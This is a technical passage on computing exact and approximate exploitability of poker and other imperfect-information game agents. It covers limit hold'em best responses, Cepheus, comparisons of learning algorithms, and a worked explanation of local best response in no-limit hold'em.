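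The two players can't hold the same card, so the program subtracts the total weight of the victim's hands that contain the responder's first card, then the total weight of those that contain the second. This subtracts the hand made up of both cards twice, so the program adds its weight back once. The result exactly matches that of the full comparison. After sorting, the work grows in proportion to the number of hands rather than its square, and the program can reuse one sort for every ending that follows the last public card. This method ran 7.7 times faster than the direct one.

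The third change uses the fact that suits have no rank in poker. Before any other cards appear, the two of hearts is worth as much as the two of spades. The program examines one deal from each set of equivalent deals and multiplies its value by the number of deals in the set. Merging equivalent suits reduces the number of possible sets of three public cards at the start of the second betting round from 22,100 to 1,755, and makes the public tree for the whole game 21.5 times smaller. The merging is valid only if the victim treats equivalent suits alike. If it plays hearts differently from spades, the investigator has to examine them separately.

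Finally, the team split the tree into subgames that different processors could work on at the same time. Seven betting sequences lead from the first round to the second, and each can be followed by any of the 1,755 sets of public cards. That makes 12,285 subgames for each seat, or 24,570 in all. A processor can work on a subgame independently of the others once it has the victim's reach probabilities at the start of that subgame. Each subgame took about four and a half minutes, for a total of 76 CPU-days, so 72 processors finished in just over a day. Combining the results at the top of the tree took less than a minute.

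Splitting the work reduced the elapsed time but not the total computation. If the other three savings multiply fully, they reduce the computation by a factor of about 18,000, and the conventional method would have taken about 3,800 CPU-years on the same processors. This figure is rough because the factor of 110 is an estimate and the factor of 7.7 applies only to the endings, but it suggests that the ten-year estimate for the conventional method was optimistic.

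These savings depend on the structure of poker. The public tree is useful because all the betting is public. In Dark Hex, where players can't see each other's moves, an outside observer learns almost nothing, so a public state contains a huge number of information sets and grouping them saves much less. Fast evaluation of endings also needs payoffs with a convenient structure, such as poker's hand rankings. Johanson and colleagues give another example, a negotiation in which each player has private information about many possible deals but only the part about the agreed deal affects the payoff.

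### When the method fails

The calculation requires the victim's whole policy. A program that stores its strategy as a table can supply this immediately, and a neural network can supply it with one evaluation per information set.

Programs that search before each move are much harder to measure, because finding their full policy means running the search in every situation. At one second per decision on one processor, this would take about 16 minutes for Leduc's 936 information sets, more than ten months for the 27 million in the 3x3 board game Abrupt Dark Hex, and ten million years for limit hold'em.

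If the search is also random, the investigator has to repeat it and count the results, much as Lisý and Bowling did with poker programs, but too few repetitions make the victim look more exploitable than it is. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses uniformly at random and the investigator samples it once. The player then seems to choose the same move every time and to have an exploitability of 1, although the true figure is 0. More samples shrink the error, but the estimate is still too high on average, because the best response exploits chance patterns in the sample that aren't part of the victim's strategy. The investigator can safely correct for this by playing the calculated response against the real victim in new games. Its expected winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

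The investigator must measure the same policy that the agent plays. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) built an agent that departs from an equilibrium strategy to try to win more from weak opponents. Before adopting a new strategy, the agent computes a best response to it over the full game tree and rejects the strategy if its exploitability exceeds a set limit. The agent then plays the complete strategy exactly as evaluated, because any change, such as dropping unlikely actions or using a default rule where its strategy table has no entry, would void the guarantee that exploitability is within the limit.

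Their experiments in Leduc show how much a change of this kind can raise exploitability. A rival method used the same model of the opponent but, at the start of each hand, chose at random between an equilibrium strategy and a best response to that model. The mixture's exploitability was 2.04 per hand, against a limit of 0.15. Measuring only the equilibrium strategy would not have revealed this.

If the victim learns during a match, the tree has to cover the whole match, and even small games become too large after a few rounds. In no-limit hold'em, a single hand already has so many possible bet sizes that even its public tree is far too large to traverse.

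### Current software and the largest routine games

OpenSpiel includes an exact best-response program that works for any small game. Rudolph and colleagues surveyed earlier papers on reinforcement learning in imperfect-information games and found that most of those reporting exact exploitability used Leduc or a game of similar size. The largest game in the survey with an exact exploitability figure had 24,576 information sets.

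Rudolph and colleagues argue that these games are too small to test a learning agent properly. An agent in Leduc meets the same few hundred situations repeatedly and has to get their probabilities almost exactly right. A large game requires a different skill, because the agent has to play well in situations it has never seen before.

Their own package for larger games, exp-a-spiel, never builds the game tree. It writes each player's policy as a list of numbers, one for each sequence of actions the player might take, where each number is the product of the player's own probabilities along that sequence. If x is the first player's list and y the second's, the first player's average payoff is

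xᵀAy

where the matrix A holds the payoffs, weighted by chance. This is called the sequence form, and it is about 1,000 times more compact than the trees of these games. With the victim's y fixed, the product Ay gives the value of each of the responder's sequences, which covers the first three steps of the algorithm above. One pass from the last decisions to the first then finds the best action at each information set. Even A is too large to store, so the program regenerates its entries as it needs them, dividing the work among processors according to the first two moves.

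Rudolph and colleagues compared the package with OpenSpiel on a 24-core server with 256 gigabytes of memory. In Liar's Dice, players roll dice in secret and take turns making higher claims about all the dice until one challenges the other. Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe with the opponent's moves hidden. In the "abrupt" versions of the board games, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn instead of choosing again.

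| Game | States | Information sets | OpenSpiel | exp-a-spiel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each | 294,883 | 24,576 | 5 s | 0.04 s |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | Out of memory | 11 s |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | Out of memory | 27 s |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | Out of memory | 27 s |
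| 3x3 Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | Out of memory | 47 s |
| 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | Out of memory | 47 s |

At these speeds, a researcher can measure every checkpoint of a training run, though the last row is about the limit of routine work. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex and Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice as the largest versions of those games for which exact exploitability can be computed within a reasonable computing budget.

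Other recent software accepts a wider range of games but handles smaller ones. *GPU-CFR*, by Li and Huang, describes a compiler that turns any two-player zero-sum game in which players forget nothing into flat arrays that suit a graphics processor. The solver and the exact evaluator both run on these arrays. Their largest example is a no-limit hold'em endgame with 36 million states, released with the poker program Libratus. After 14 seconds of solving, their strategy had an exploitability of 10.8 chips, in a game worth about 544 chips to the first player. At around 570 bytes per state, the solver would need about 17 terabytes for Abrupt Dark Hex.

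*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the sequence form, but finds the best responses with a linear program and averages the gains over the players. Another approach is to design games in which exploitability is easy to calculate. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) introduces long games of this kind, in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it finds any reward. It introduces them because earlier games with fast exact measurements, including those of Rudolph and colleagues, required little exploration.

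Information-set counts from different tools may not be comparable. Li and Huang list 4,620 for Leduc instead of the usual 936 because they count both players' views of every state, including the endings, where nobody has a decision to make. Two programs may also run slightly different games under the same name. When Li and Huang rebuilt one of their poker endgames in OpenSpiel's format, they had to reduce the stacks because the nominal size would have given the players a third bet size. Two separately written solvers, one for each version, then agreed on exploitability to 14 decimal places. Li and Huang couldn't run OpenSpiel's own solvers on the endgame because OpenSpiel lists all 1,624,350 ways to deal two hands from a full deck, while the endgame allows only 9,161.

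Exact best responses in small games are also useful for scoring agents that try to exploit others. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent to take advantage of opponents' habits and tested it against scripted players in Kuhn and Leduc. In Kuhn, the agent's average winnings from unfamiliar opponents hardly seemed to improve with training. When they divided its winnings from each opponent by what a best response would have earned, the score rose steadily. Much of the improvement came against opponents from whom even a best response could win little, so it barely changed the average.

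Researchers now routinely calculate exact exploitability in no-limit endgames. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) calculates it for two endgames that begin after the last public card, with pots of 5 and 37.5 big blinds and two bet sizes. These figures are exact only for the endgame as defined. The calculation fixes the probabilities of each player's possible hands at the start of the endgame, so the figures exclude any mistakes earlier in the hand. They also exclude anything an attacker could gain by using bet sizes outside the game tree.

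For the full no-limit game, researchers still calculate a lower bound on exploitability. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) trains a hold'em strategy for four days on a GPU and measures its checkpoints with local best response, which takes about 12 CPU-hours per checkpoint. Johanson and colleagues needed 76 CPU-days to compute the exact value in limit hold'em.

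## What exact measurement showed about limit hold'em programs

Until exact measurement became possible in 2011, researchers judged limit hold'em programs by match results. Johanson and colleagues then used about ten CPU-years to measure the exploitability of more than three dozen strategies, including seven entries in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

### Seven programs from the 2010 competition

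The middle column gives each program's average result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry, with a 95% confidence interval. Both columns are in mbb per hand.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
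| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

A best response would win 300 mbb per hand from Rockhopper, more than twice what it would win from either version of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's entry. Yet Rockhopper came out ahead of all six opponents. Its lead over Hyperborean.TBR was within the margin of error. Four of the six lost to it by 9 mbb per hand or less, and the exploitability of those four ranges from 135 to 399 mbb per hand.

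Ranking the six opponents by their losses to Rockhopper gives nearly the same order as ranking them by exploitability, and Littlerock did worst on both measures. But the sizes of the losses are misleading. GGValuta and PULPO had almost the same result against Rockhopper, although PULPO's exploitability is 162 mbb higher. Rockhopper's winnings are also loose lower bounds on exploitability. It won 18% of what a best response would win from Littlerock, and only 2% of what a best response would win from PULPO.

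All seven programs are still much harder to exploit than simple fixed rules. A player who always calls is exploitable for 1,163 mbb per hand, one who always raises for 3,698, and one who calls or raises with equal probability for 2,407.

### Why winning and being hard to exploit come apart

In a match, a mistake costs money only if the opponent's play reaches the situation where the mistake occurs and then exploits it. Most top entrants in the competition tried to approximate an equilibrium, so they didn't look for their opponents' mistakes. They had also built their strategies in similar ways. If two programs both treat a certain pair of hands as the same, neither can exploit the other's failure to tell them apart, but a best response can.

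A designer may also accept higher exploitability to win more. PULPO won the 2010 bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against the whole field. Its strategy is deterministic, so an opponent who knows it can rule out every hand with which PULPO would have acted differently. Johanson and colleagues explain that deterministic play gives up some safety in return for better results against weak opponents.

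### Larger abstractions usually helped

In a toy poker game, researchers had found cases where dividing the groups of hands more finely produced a much more exploitable strategy. Designers of hold'em programs had spent years building larger abstractions because they believed these would make their programs harder to exploit. If the same thing happened in hold'em, some of that effort might have been making the programs easier to exploit.

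Johanson and colleagues tested four ways of grouping hands, each at several sizes. With all four, exploitability fell as the abstraction grew, although each increase in size helped less than the one before. Two of their comparisons split every group in an abstraction into two. This kind of change had increased exploitability in the toy game, but in hold'em both splits lowered it slightly.

They also plotted five of the University of Alberta's programs from 2007, 2008 and 2010, and exploitability fell steadily as the abstractions grew. The 2009 entry is not among the five. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives its exploitability as 441, compared with 267 for the 2008 entry. The designers had solved the 2009 abstraction in separate pieces, which allowed them to make it much finer but gave no guarantee about exploitability. So a larger abstraction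 will probably make a program less exploitable if the designers can solve it as a whole, but a finer one solved in pieces can make the program much more exploitable.

### More computation could make a strategy worse

Johanson and colleagues also measured exploitability at intervals while counterfactual regret minimization was solving the abstract game. In the full game, it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even as it kept falling in the abstract game. They compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

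*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) gives figures for two abstractions of 57 million information sets each. The first divides hands into 10 groups per round. The exploitability of its strategy reached 277 after 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, then rose to 305. The second has 9,000 groups, which fit in the same number of information sets because the program doesn't keep track of which groups its hand belonged to in earlier rounds. The exploitability of its strategy reached 241 within an hour, then rose to 289.

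A likely explanation is that the algorithm's guarantee covers only opponents confined to the same abstraction. Early in training, the algorithm removes crude mistakes that any opponent could exploit. Later, it fits the strategy more and more closely to an opponent who, unlike a real one, can't tell the hands in a group apart. A designer who watches only the abstract game can't tell when to stop training.

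### Slightly wrong payoffs gave better strategies

The Alberta group built a program called Polaris for a 2008 match against human professionals and included some deliberately aggressive strategies. To make these, they changed the payoffs, for example by giving the winner of a hand 7% extra without charging the loser more, and then solved the altered game. They expected such strategies to be flawed in theory but thought they might win more from weak opponents.

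When Johanson and colleagues measured these strategies under the real payoffs, the altered ones were slightly less exploitable. Exploitability was 235.3 for the unaltered strategy and 227.5 for the one with the 7% bonus. They then tried bonuses from −25% to 25% in a smaller abstraction. Exploitability there was 267.2 with no bonus, 261.2 with 4% and 261.4 with 7%.

They suggest that the change may mask some of the errors that abstraction causes, but they call the result surprising and leave the explanation open. The improvement at 4% is only about 2%, and it may not carry over to other abstractions. Match play would have been unlikely to detect it, since the 95% interval for an ordinary 100,000-hand match is ±31 mbb, according to Bowling and colleagues.

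### Training against a best response

An equilibrium of the abstract game can be far more exploitable than the least exploitable strategy the same abstraction can represent. In 2012, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR-BR, an algorithm that finds this least exploitable strategy directly. The learner uses the abstraction, but its opponent sees the full game and plays a best response to the learner's current strategy.

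CFR-BR needs a new best response at every step, and calculating one for the whole game each time would be far too slow. It therefore deals the public cards for the early rounds at random and calculates a best response only for the part of the game that follows. In the early rounds, the opponent learns by ordinary regret minimization. CFR-BR can discard the calculated part after each step, so with a split after the second betting round, the opponent takes about 1 gigabyte of memory on 48 processors. Storing the opponent's full strategy for the whole game would take 140 terabytes.

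The team first tested CFR-BR on a two-round version of hold'em, which is small enough to store the unabstracted opponent. With a coarse abstraction, ordinary CFR gave the learner an exploitability of 144 when both players used the abstraction and 81 when only the learner did. CFR-BR also reached 81. The results for full limit hold'em, in mbb per hand, were as follows.

| Abstraction | Information sets | Ordinary CFR | CFR-BR |
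|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups per round | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 groups, earlier ones forgotten | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

Even a strategy small enough to fit on a floppy disk, with two groups of hands per round, had an exploitability of 218, lower than that of five of the seven 2010 programs. The team could also compare abstractions by the best strategy each one allowed. Across three abstractions of the same size that sorted hands by different measures of strength, the exploitability of the best strategy ranged from 87 to 107.

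Training a learner to minimize exact exploitability avoids a common problem with other measures, where the learner finds ways to score well without improving. A low exploitability score limits how much the strategy can lose on average to any legal opponent, but it doesn't ensure that the strategy wins matches. The CFR-BR strategies in the first two rows lost to the ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstractions, by about 25 mbb per hand with 10 groups and 18 with 9,000. They also lost more to Hyperborean 2011 than the ordinary strategies did. CFR-BR does worse against these opponents because it gives up some winnings to protect against attacks they couldn't make.

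### Cepheus and the claim that the game is solved

In January 2015, the Alberta group announced a limit hold'em strategy called Cepheus, with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. It uses no abstraction beyond merging hands that differ only in suit. Bowling and colleagues computed it with CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization. CFR+ keeps each action's running regret from falling below zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time can return as soon as it becomes useful. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and filled 10.9 terabytes of disk.

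The same calculation put close bounds on the value of the game. Against any opponent, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb per hand on average as dealer and loses at most 89.7 on average in the other seat. The game's value to the dealer must lie between these two figures. The gap of 2 mbb is twice Cepheus's exploitability, because exploitability is averaged over the two seats.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved", meaning that a lifetime of play could not show with 95% confidence that the strategy falls short of perfect. They imagine someone who plays a flawless best response to Cepheus at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb. This gives

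hands played = 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 ≈ 61.3 million

threshold = 1.64 × 5,000 / √61.3 million ≈ 1.05 mbb per hand

Against a perfect strategy, the player's average would exceed this threshold by luck alone in only one lifetime out of 20. Cepheus's exploitability is below the threshold, so Bowling and colleagues consider the game essentially solved.

The arithmetic is right, but the margin is narrow. A best responder wins 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average, with a standard error of 0.64 over a lifetime of play, and needs to exceed 1.05. It would do so in about 46% of lifetimes. A 95% chance of exceeding the threshold would require about 277 million hands, or four and a half lifetimes. The expected winnings are also not trivial, at around 60,000 big blinds over a lifetime, although a standard deviation of 39,000 leaves a 6% chance of finishing with a loss.

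The threshold also depends on how people play. Computers play faster, and they can reduce the effect of luck by playing each deal twice with the seats swapped. Bowling and colleagues did this in eight matches of 2 million hands each, a total of about a quarter of the imagined lifetime. Their typical interval of ±2.6 mbb implies a standard deviation of only about 1,900 mbb per hand. If that figure held for a best responder, about 39 million hands would be enough for the 95% chance, less than one lifetime. The standard deviation might be higher, since swapping seats cancels less luck when the two players' strategies differ more.

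So a computer could detect the remaining weakness by playing enough hands, but the exact calculation had already measured it without any play. The claim holds for human opponents, because no person could memorise a best response to Cepheus or play 61 million hands without error.

A nearly perfect program played the eight matches against older programs, so these matches give the clearest comparison between match losses and exploitability. All figures are in mbb per hand.

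| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The figures for the last two programs differ slightly from those in the 2012 paper. All of these programs lost less than 30 mbb per hand. The most exploitable one, from 2009, lost less than the four older programs, and CFR-BR did no better than Hyperborean 2011, although it was about a third as exploitable.

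Bowling and colleagues put Cepheus online and later analysed 821 usernames with at least 500 games each. They ranked players on half of their games and scored them on the other half, so that luck wouldn't inflate the top group's results. Cepheus won 87 mbb per hand from the best fifth of players and 225 from the worst fifth.

### Comparing learning algorithms by exact exploitability

Researchers now use exact scores mainly to compare learning algorithms, in games small enough to measure repeatedly. The largest comparison, a 2025 study by Rudolph and colleagues, covered seven algorithms and five games. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times, for 5,250 training runs of 10 million steps each. They then ran the five best combinations ten more times each from new random starting points, adding 1,750 runs, so that a lucky first run couldn't decide the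 result. The whole study took more than 345,000 CPU-hours.

| Algorithm | Approach | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and MMD | Ordinary policy-gradient methods | Lowest overall, and roughly equal to one another |
| R-NaD | A less standard policy-gradient method | Usually higher, close in a few cases |
| NFSP | Learns a best response to the average of its past policies | Usually higher, close in a few cases |
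| PSRO | Learns a best response to an equilibrium mixture of its past policies | Mostly poor, with a few perfect runs in Dark Hex |
| ESCHER | Regret minimization with neural networks | Poor in every game |

In this study, matches between the trained agents gave much the same ranking.

Rudolph and colleagues had predicted this outcome, so they published every run and took most of the code from outside sources. Even so, the starting settings may have favoured the winning policy-gradient methods. These did best with a bonus for random play of 0.05 to 0.2, and the search started them at 0.05, a value from earlier work on hidden-information games. Popular software libraries use 0.01 or less. NFSP's starting settings came from an example for Leduc, a far smaller game. The study also tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of successors. The results are good evidence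 that researchers had underrated ordinary methods, but they don't show as clearly that the alternatives can't compete.

The ranking also only compares the algorithms with one another. In a check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues found that MMD still had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. The best solvers that store the whole strategy in a table got below 0.001 in both.

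*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves on these results. It identifies a source of noise in PPO, which evaluates an action partly by what happens after later, randomly chosen actions. In most single-player games, this randomness fades as the agent learns, but in a game like poker a good policy keeps randomising. A modified algorithm called VRPO averages over the later actions instead. In three of the games from the 2025 study, with five runs per algorithm, VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of every other tuned algorithm, and it used about 5% more computation. The other algorithms, including PPO, also improved on the results that Rudolph and colleagues reported.

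In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) changed the policy that PPO is drawn towards during training. They replaced the usual choice, uniformly random play, which keeps pulling the agent towards bad actions as well as good ones, with a moving average of the agent's past network weights. The two choices performed about equally well in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors. When the researchers added a forfeit action that was always worse than playing on, the moving average gave lower exploitability.

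They also made the games harder to learn in a way that still allowed exact measurement. To choose rock, for example, a player has to walk to the right square on a small grid, and forfeits if time runs out. Neither player can see the other walking, so an exact calculation can turn each walking policy into probabilities of rock, paper, scissors and forfeit. The new method again did better on average over 24 runs, but the largest underlying games were Kuhn poker and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel.

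Researchers still use matches when exact scores aren't available. *BluffJAX* reports exact exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker. A neural-network version of CFR nearly solved Kuhn in 100 iterations but struggled with Leduc. For six other games, the paper compares two learning algorithms by their results against a single opponent, trained beforehand with one of the two. The algorithm used to train the opponent had the higher average in three of the six games, but results against one opponent can't show which algorithm's policies are harder to exploit.

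## Running a local best response in no-limit poker

In full no-limit hold'em, where nobody can calculate an exact best response, the usual attacker is Lisý and Bowling's local best response (LBR). LBR plays ordinary hands against the victim and makes a short calculation each time it has to act, instead of working out a whole strategy in advance. Its average winnings per hand are the estimate of exploitability.

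LBR has the victim's policy, so it can track the exact probability of every pair of private cards the victim might hold. Poker players call this set of probabilities a range. The calculation also makes the crude assumption that neither player will bet again after LBR acts and the victim decides whether to fold.

### The procedure

Let π(h) be the probability that the victim holds hand h, and let σ(s, h, a) be the probability that the victim takes action a with that hand in public state s. P is the number of chips in the pot, and c is the number LBR must add to call.

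1. At the start, give equal probability to every hand the victim could hold. LBR sees its own two cards, which leaves 1,225 of the 1,326 possible hands. When public cards appear, rule out the hands that contain them.
2. After each action a by the victim, update the range by Bayes' rule. Multiply each hand's probability by the probability of that action with that hand, then rescale so that the total is 1:

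   new π(h) = π(h) · σ(s, h, a) / Σₖ π(k) · σ(s, k, a)

3. On LBR's turn, find w, the chance that its hand wins if both players check to the end. To do this, deal out every possible set of remaining public cards and average the results against the range. A tie counts as half a win.
4. Calculate the value of calling, or of checking if c is zero:

   U(call) = w · P − (1 − w) · c

5. For each bet under consideration, let b be the number of chips LBR would add beyond a call, and let s′ be the public state after the bet. Find the chance f that the victim folds, the range π′ that remains if it doesn't, and LBR's chance w′ of beating that range:

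   f = Σₕ π(h) · σ(s′, h, fold)

   π′(h) = π(h) · [1 − σ(s′, h, fold)] / (1 − f)

   U(b) = f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + b) − (1 − w′) · (c + b)]

6. Folding is worth 0, because chips already in the pot are gone. Play the action with the highest value, or fold if no value is above 0.

The fold probability in step 5 is the probability that the victim folds after LBR bets. Lisý and Bowling's pseudocode uses the same symbol for the state before and after the bet, but their text makes the meaning clear. The last formula treats every response other than a fold as a call, so it ignores raises by the victim.

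### A worked decision

Suppose all five public cards are on the table, the pot holds 10 chips and the victim acts first. The victim's hand is equally likely to be strong, medium or weak, and LBR's hand beats only the weak ones. The victim always checks with medium and weak hands but bets with half of its strong ones. It checks, so LBR updates the range.

| Victim's hand | Probability before | Chance of checking | Product | Probability after |
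|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Weak | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.4 |

The products add up to 5/6, and dividing each by 5/6 gives the last column. LBR has nothing to call and wins a showdown with probability 0.4, so checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips.

Suppose the victim would fold everything except its strong hands to a bet of 10. Then f is 0.8. LBR can't win if the victim calls, so w′ is 0:

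U(10) = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

LBR therefore bluffs. By betting, it gives up the 4 chips it could expect from checking, but wins the pot when medium hands that would have beaten it fold. The victim could remove the incentive to bluff by calling with more than a quarter of its medium hands, because the chance of a fold would then drop below 0.7 and betting would be worth less than the 4 chips from checking.

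In this example, the two values are exact because a check ends the hand, and if the victim raised after a bet, LBR could fold and lose the same 10 chips. Earlier in a hand, more betting can follow, so the values are only estimates.

### Why the winnings are a lower bound

LBR chooses its actions using its own cards, the public cards, the betting so far and the victim's policy. A best response has the same information, so LBR is a legal opponent. Its expected winnings when the players alternate seats are therefore a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

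This argument holds even if the assumption that nobody will bet again is false. The assumption affects which actions LBR chooses, but the measured figure comes from the chips that change hands in complete games. Averaging the values from steps 4 and 5 instead could give a figure above the true exploitability. For example, the value of calling assumes that LBR will see the remaining cards for free, but the victim may bet and force LBR to fold or pay more.

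Lisý and Bowling also suggest that a strategy that does substantially better against LBR is likely closer to an equilibrium. This is plausible for two similar programs, but it doesn't follow from the lower bound. A victim can do well against LBR because it makes few mistakes or because it makes mistakes that LBR can't find.

If LBR loses, the result gives no useful bound. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* gives an LBR value of −1,622.7 ± 158.9 for its final hold'em strategy. If the unit is mbb per hand, as in the paper's match results, LBR lost more than twice what it would have lost by folding every hand. Part of the loss may be because LBR always checked or called in the first two rounds of this test, so it had to call large early bets even with poor hands. Since LBR was so far from a best response, its loss doesn't show that the strategy is hard to exploit.

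### Always calling, and the cost of greed

Lisý and Bowling first tested LBR on simple victims that ignore their cards. One of them always calls and never bets or folds, so a best response can check until all the public cards are out, then bet everything if its hand is more likely to win than lose.

The best response goes all-in on half of its hands. A hand in the better half beats about three quarters of the hands the victim could hold, so with stacks of 200 big blinds, the average gain per hand is

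½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds

The small pots that the best response checks to the end hardly change the total, so the victim's exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand, or 50,000 mbb. Local best response (LBR) won only 34 big blinds per hand when it could make a pot-sized or all-in bet in every round. It won 49 when it checked through the first two rounds and could bet only in the last two.

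LBR does worse with more freedom because it bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%. Suppose each player has put one big blind into the pot and has 199 left, and LBR's hand has a 55% chance of winning. Its formulas value a check at 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 big blinds and an all-in bet at

0.55 × (2 + 199) − 0.45 × 199 = 21

Now suppose the remaining cards will raise the chance of winning to 95% half the time and lower it to 15% otherwise. A player who waits can go all-in in the first case, winning 181 big blinds on average, and check in the second, winning 0.3 on average. Waiting is therefore worth about 91 big blinds, more than four times as much as betting now. LBR's formula for checking leaves out this gain because it assumes no bets will follow.

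According to Lisý and Bowling, LBR would win the full 50 in expectation if it acted only in the last round, when no cards remain to change the odds. Waiting until then is ideal against a victim that always calls, but against one that bets and folds, LBR would fail to exploit any mistakes in the first three rounds.

They ran the same tests on two other victims. One calls half the time and otherwise makes a random raise, and the other picks any legal action at random. The table gives LBR's winnings in big blinds per hand, with 95% confidence margins of 0.7 or less. LBR always checks or calls in the rounds where it doesn't calculate an action.

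| Actions LBR considers | Rounds in which it chooses | Always calls | Calls or raises | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All four | 0 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Fold, call | Last two | 0 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | All four | 34.0 | 23.1 | 39.1 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | 49.0 | 24.4 | 80.7 |

When LBR can only fold or call, it wins nothing from the always-call player, since both players call every time and the better hand takes a small pot. Waiting doesn't always increase LBR's winnings. Under the same restriction, it more than doubled them against the player that calls or raises but cut them from 15.7 to 2.2 against the random player.

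The ranking of the victims by exploitability also depends on the settings. Of the last two players, the random one seems harder to exploit in the second row, but the fourth row shows that it loses at least 80.7 big blinds per hand to a best response. Running only the second setting would give a correct lower bound for each player but probably the wrong idea of which is more exploitable.

### Choosing the bets and the rounds

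An investigator has to give LBR a list of bet sizes. In the worked decision, a bet of 10 was worth 6 chips. Suppose the victim also calls a bet of 5 with its medium hands, but responds to a bet of 20 as it does to a bet of 10. A bet of 5 is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, and a bet of 20 is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the list contains only 5 and 20, LBR can't do better than the 4 chips it gets by checking, so it misses most of the victim's mistake.

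A victim that folds to every bet shows the effect of leaving all bets off LBR's list of actions. *DeepStack* (2017), the paper that introduced a no-limit program of the same name, includes a version of this player that checks when there is nothing to call. LBR won 250 mbb per hand from it with only fold and call, and 750 when it could also bet. With bets, LBR collects the victim's blind in either seat. Without them, it collects only the small blind, because a victim in the big blind checks to a showdown that each player wins half the time. An investigator can test an LBR program against this player.

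The short list in the last two rows of the table is common. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* uses it in the last two rounds, and always checks or calls before that to give the victim more chances to make mistakes. The longest list that Lisý and Bowling used has 56 bets. One is all-in, and the other 55 are fractions of the pot given by

0.05 × 1.15ᵏ, for k = 0 to 54

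The bet sizes therefore run from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot. If the rules don't allow a size, LBR evaluates the minimum bet or an all-in bet instead.

The list of bet sizes can also help identify the source of a weakness. If LBR uses only sizes from the smaller game that the victim's designers solved, the victim never has to map an unfamiliar bet to a familiar one. If the designers solved that game almost exactly, any winnings then come from the way they grouped the hands. Adding other sizes tests how the victim handles unfamiliar bets, and a few can be enough. One test strategy distinguishes every hand but includes only pot-sized and all-in bets. It lost 1,849 mbb per hand when LBR could use five sizes and 2,403 when LBR could use 56.

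Giving LBR more bet sizes can also lower its winnings. Timbers and colleagues consider this a flaw in LBR, since a player with more options could always ignore the extra ones. They cite cases from Lisý and Bowling's data in which LBR won more with only fold and call than with 56 bets added. Against the University of Alberta's 2013 competition entry, for example, adding the bets in all four rounds cut LBR's winnings from 1,048 mbb per hand to 619. Adding bets never lowers the highest value LBR calculates at a decision, but the action with that value may earn less than another over the rest of the hand.

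*DeepStack* gives a reason for this. An action that looks good at the time may prevent LBR from exploiting a larger mistake later. For example, the victim may fold to an early bet while the pot is small. If LBR waits, the pot may grow, and the victim's later mistakes will cost more.

No rule gives the best LBR settings for every victim, so it is sensible to run several and report the largest bound, as the DeepStack team did. LBR's expected winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability under any settings, because it always plays legally. With many settings and few hands, though, the highest average will be partly luck, so the investigator should play new hands with the best settings before reporting a figure.

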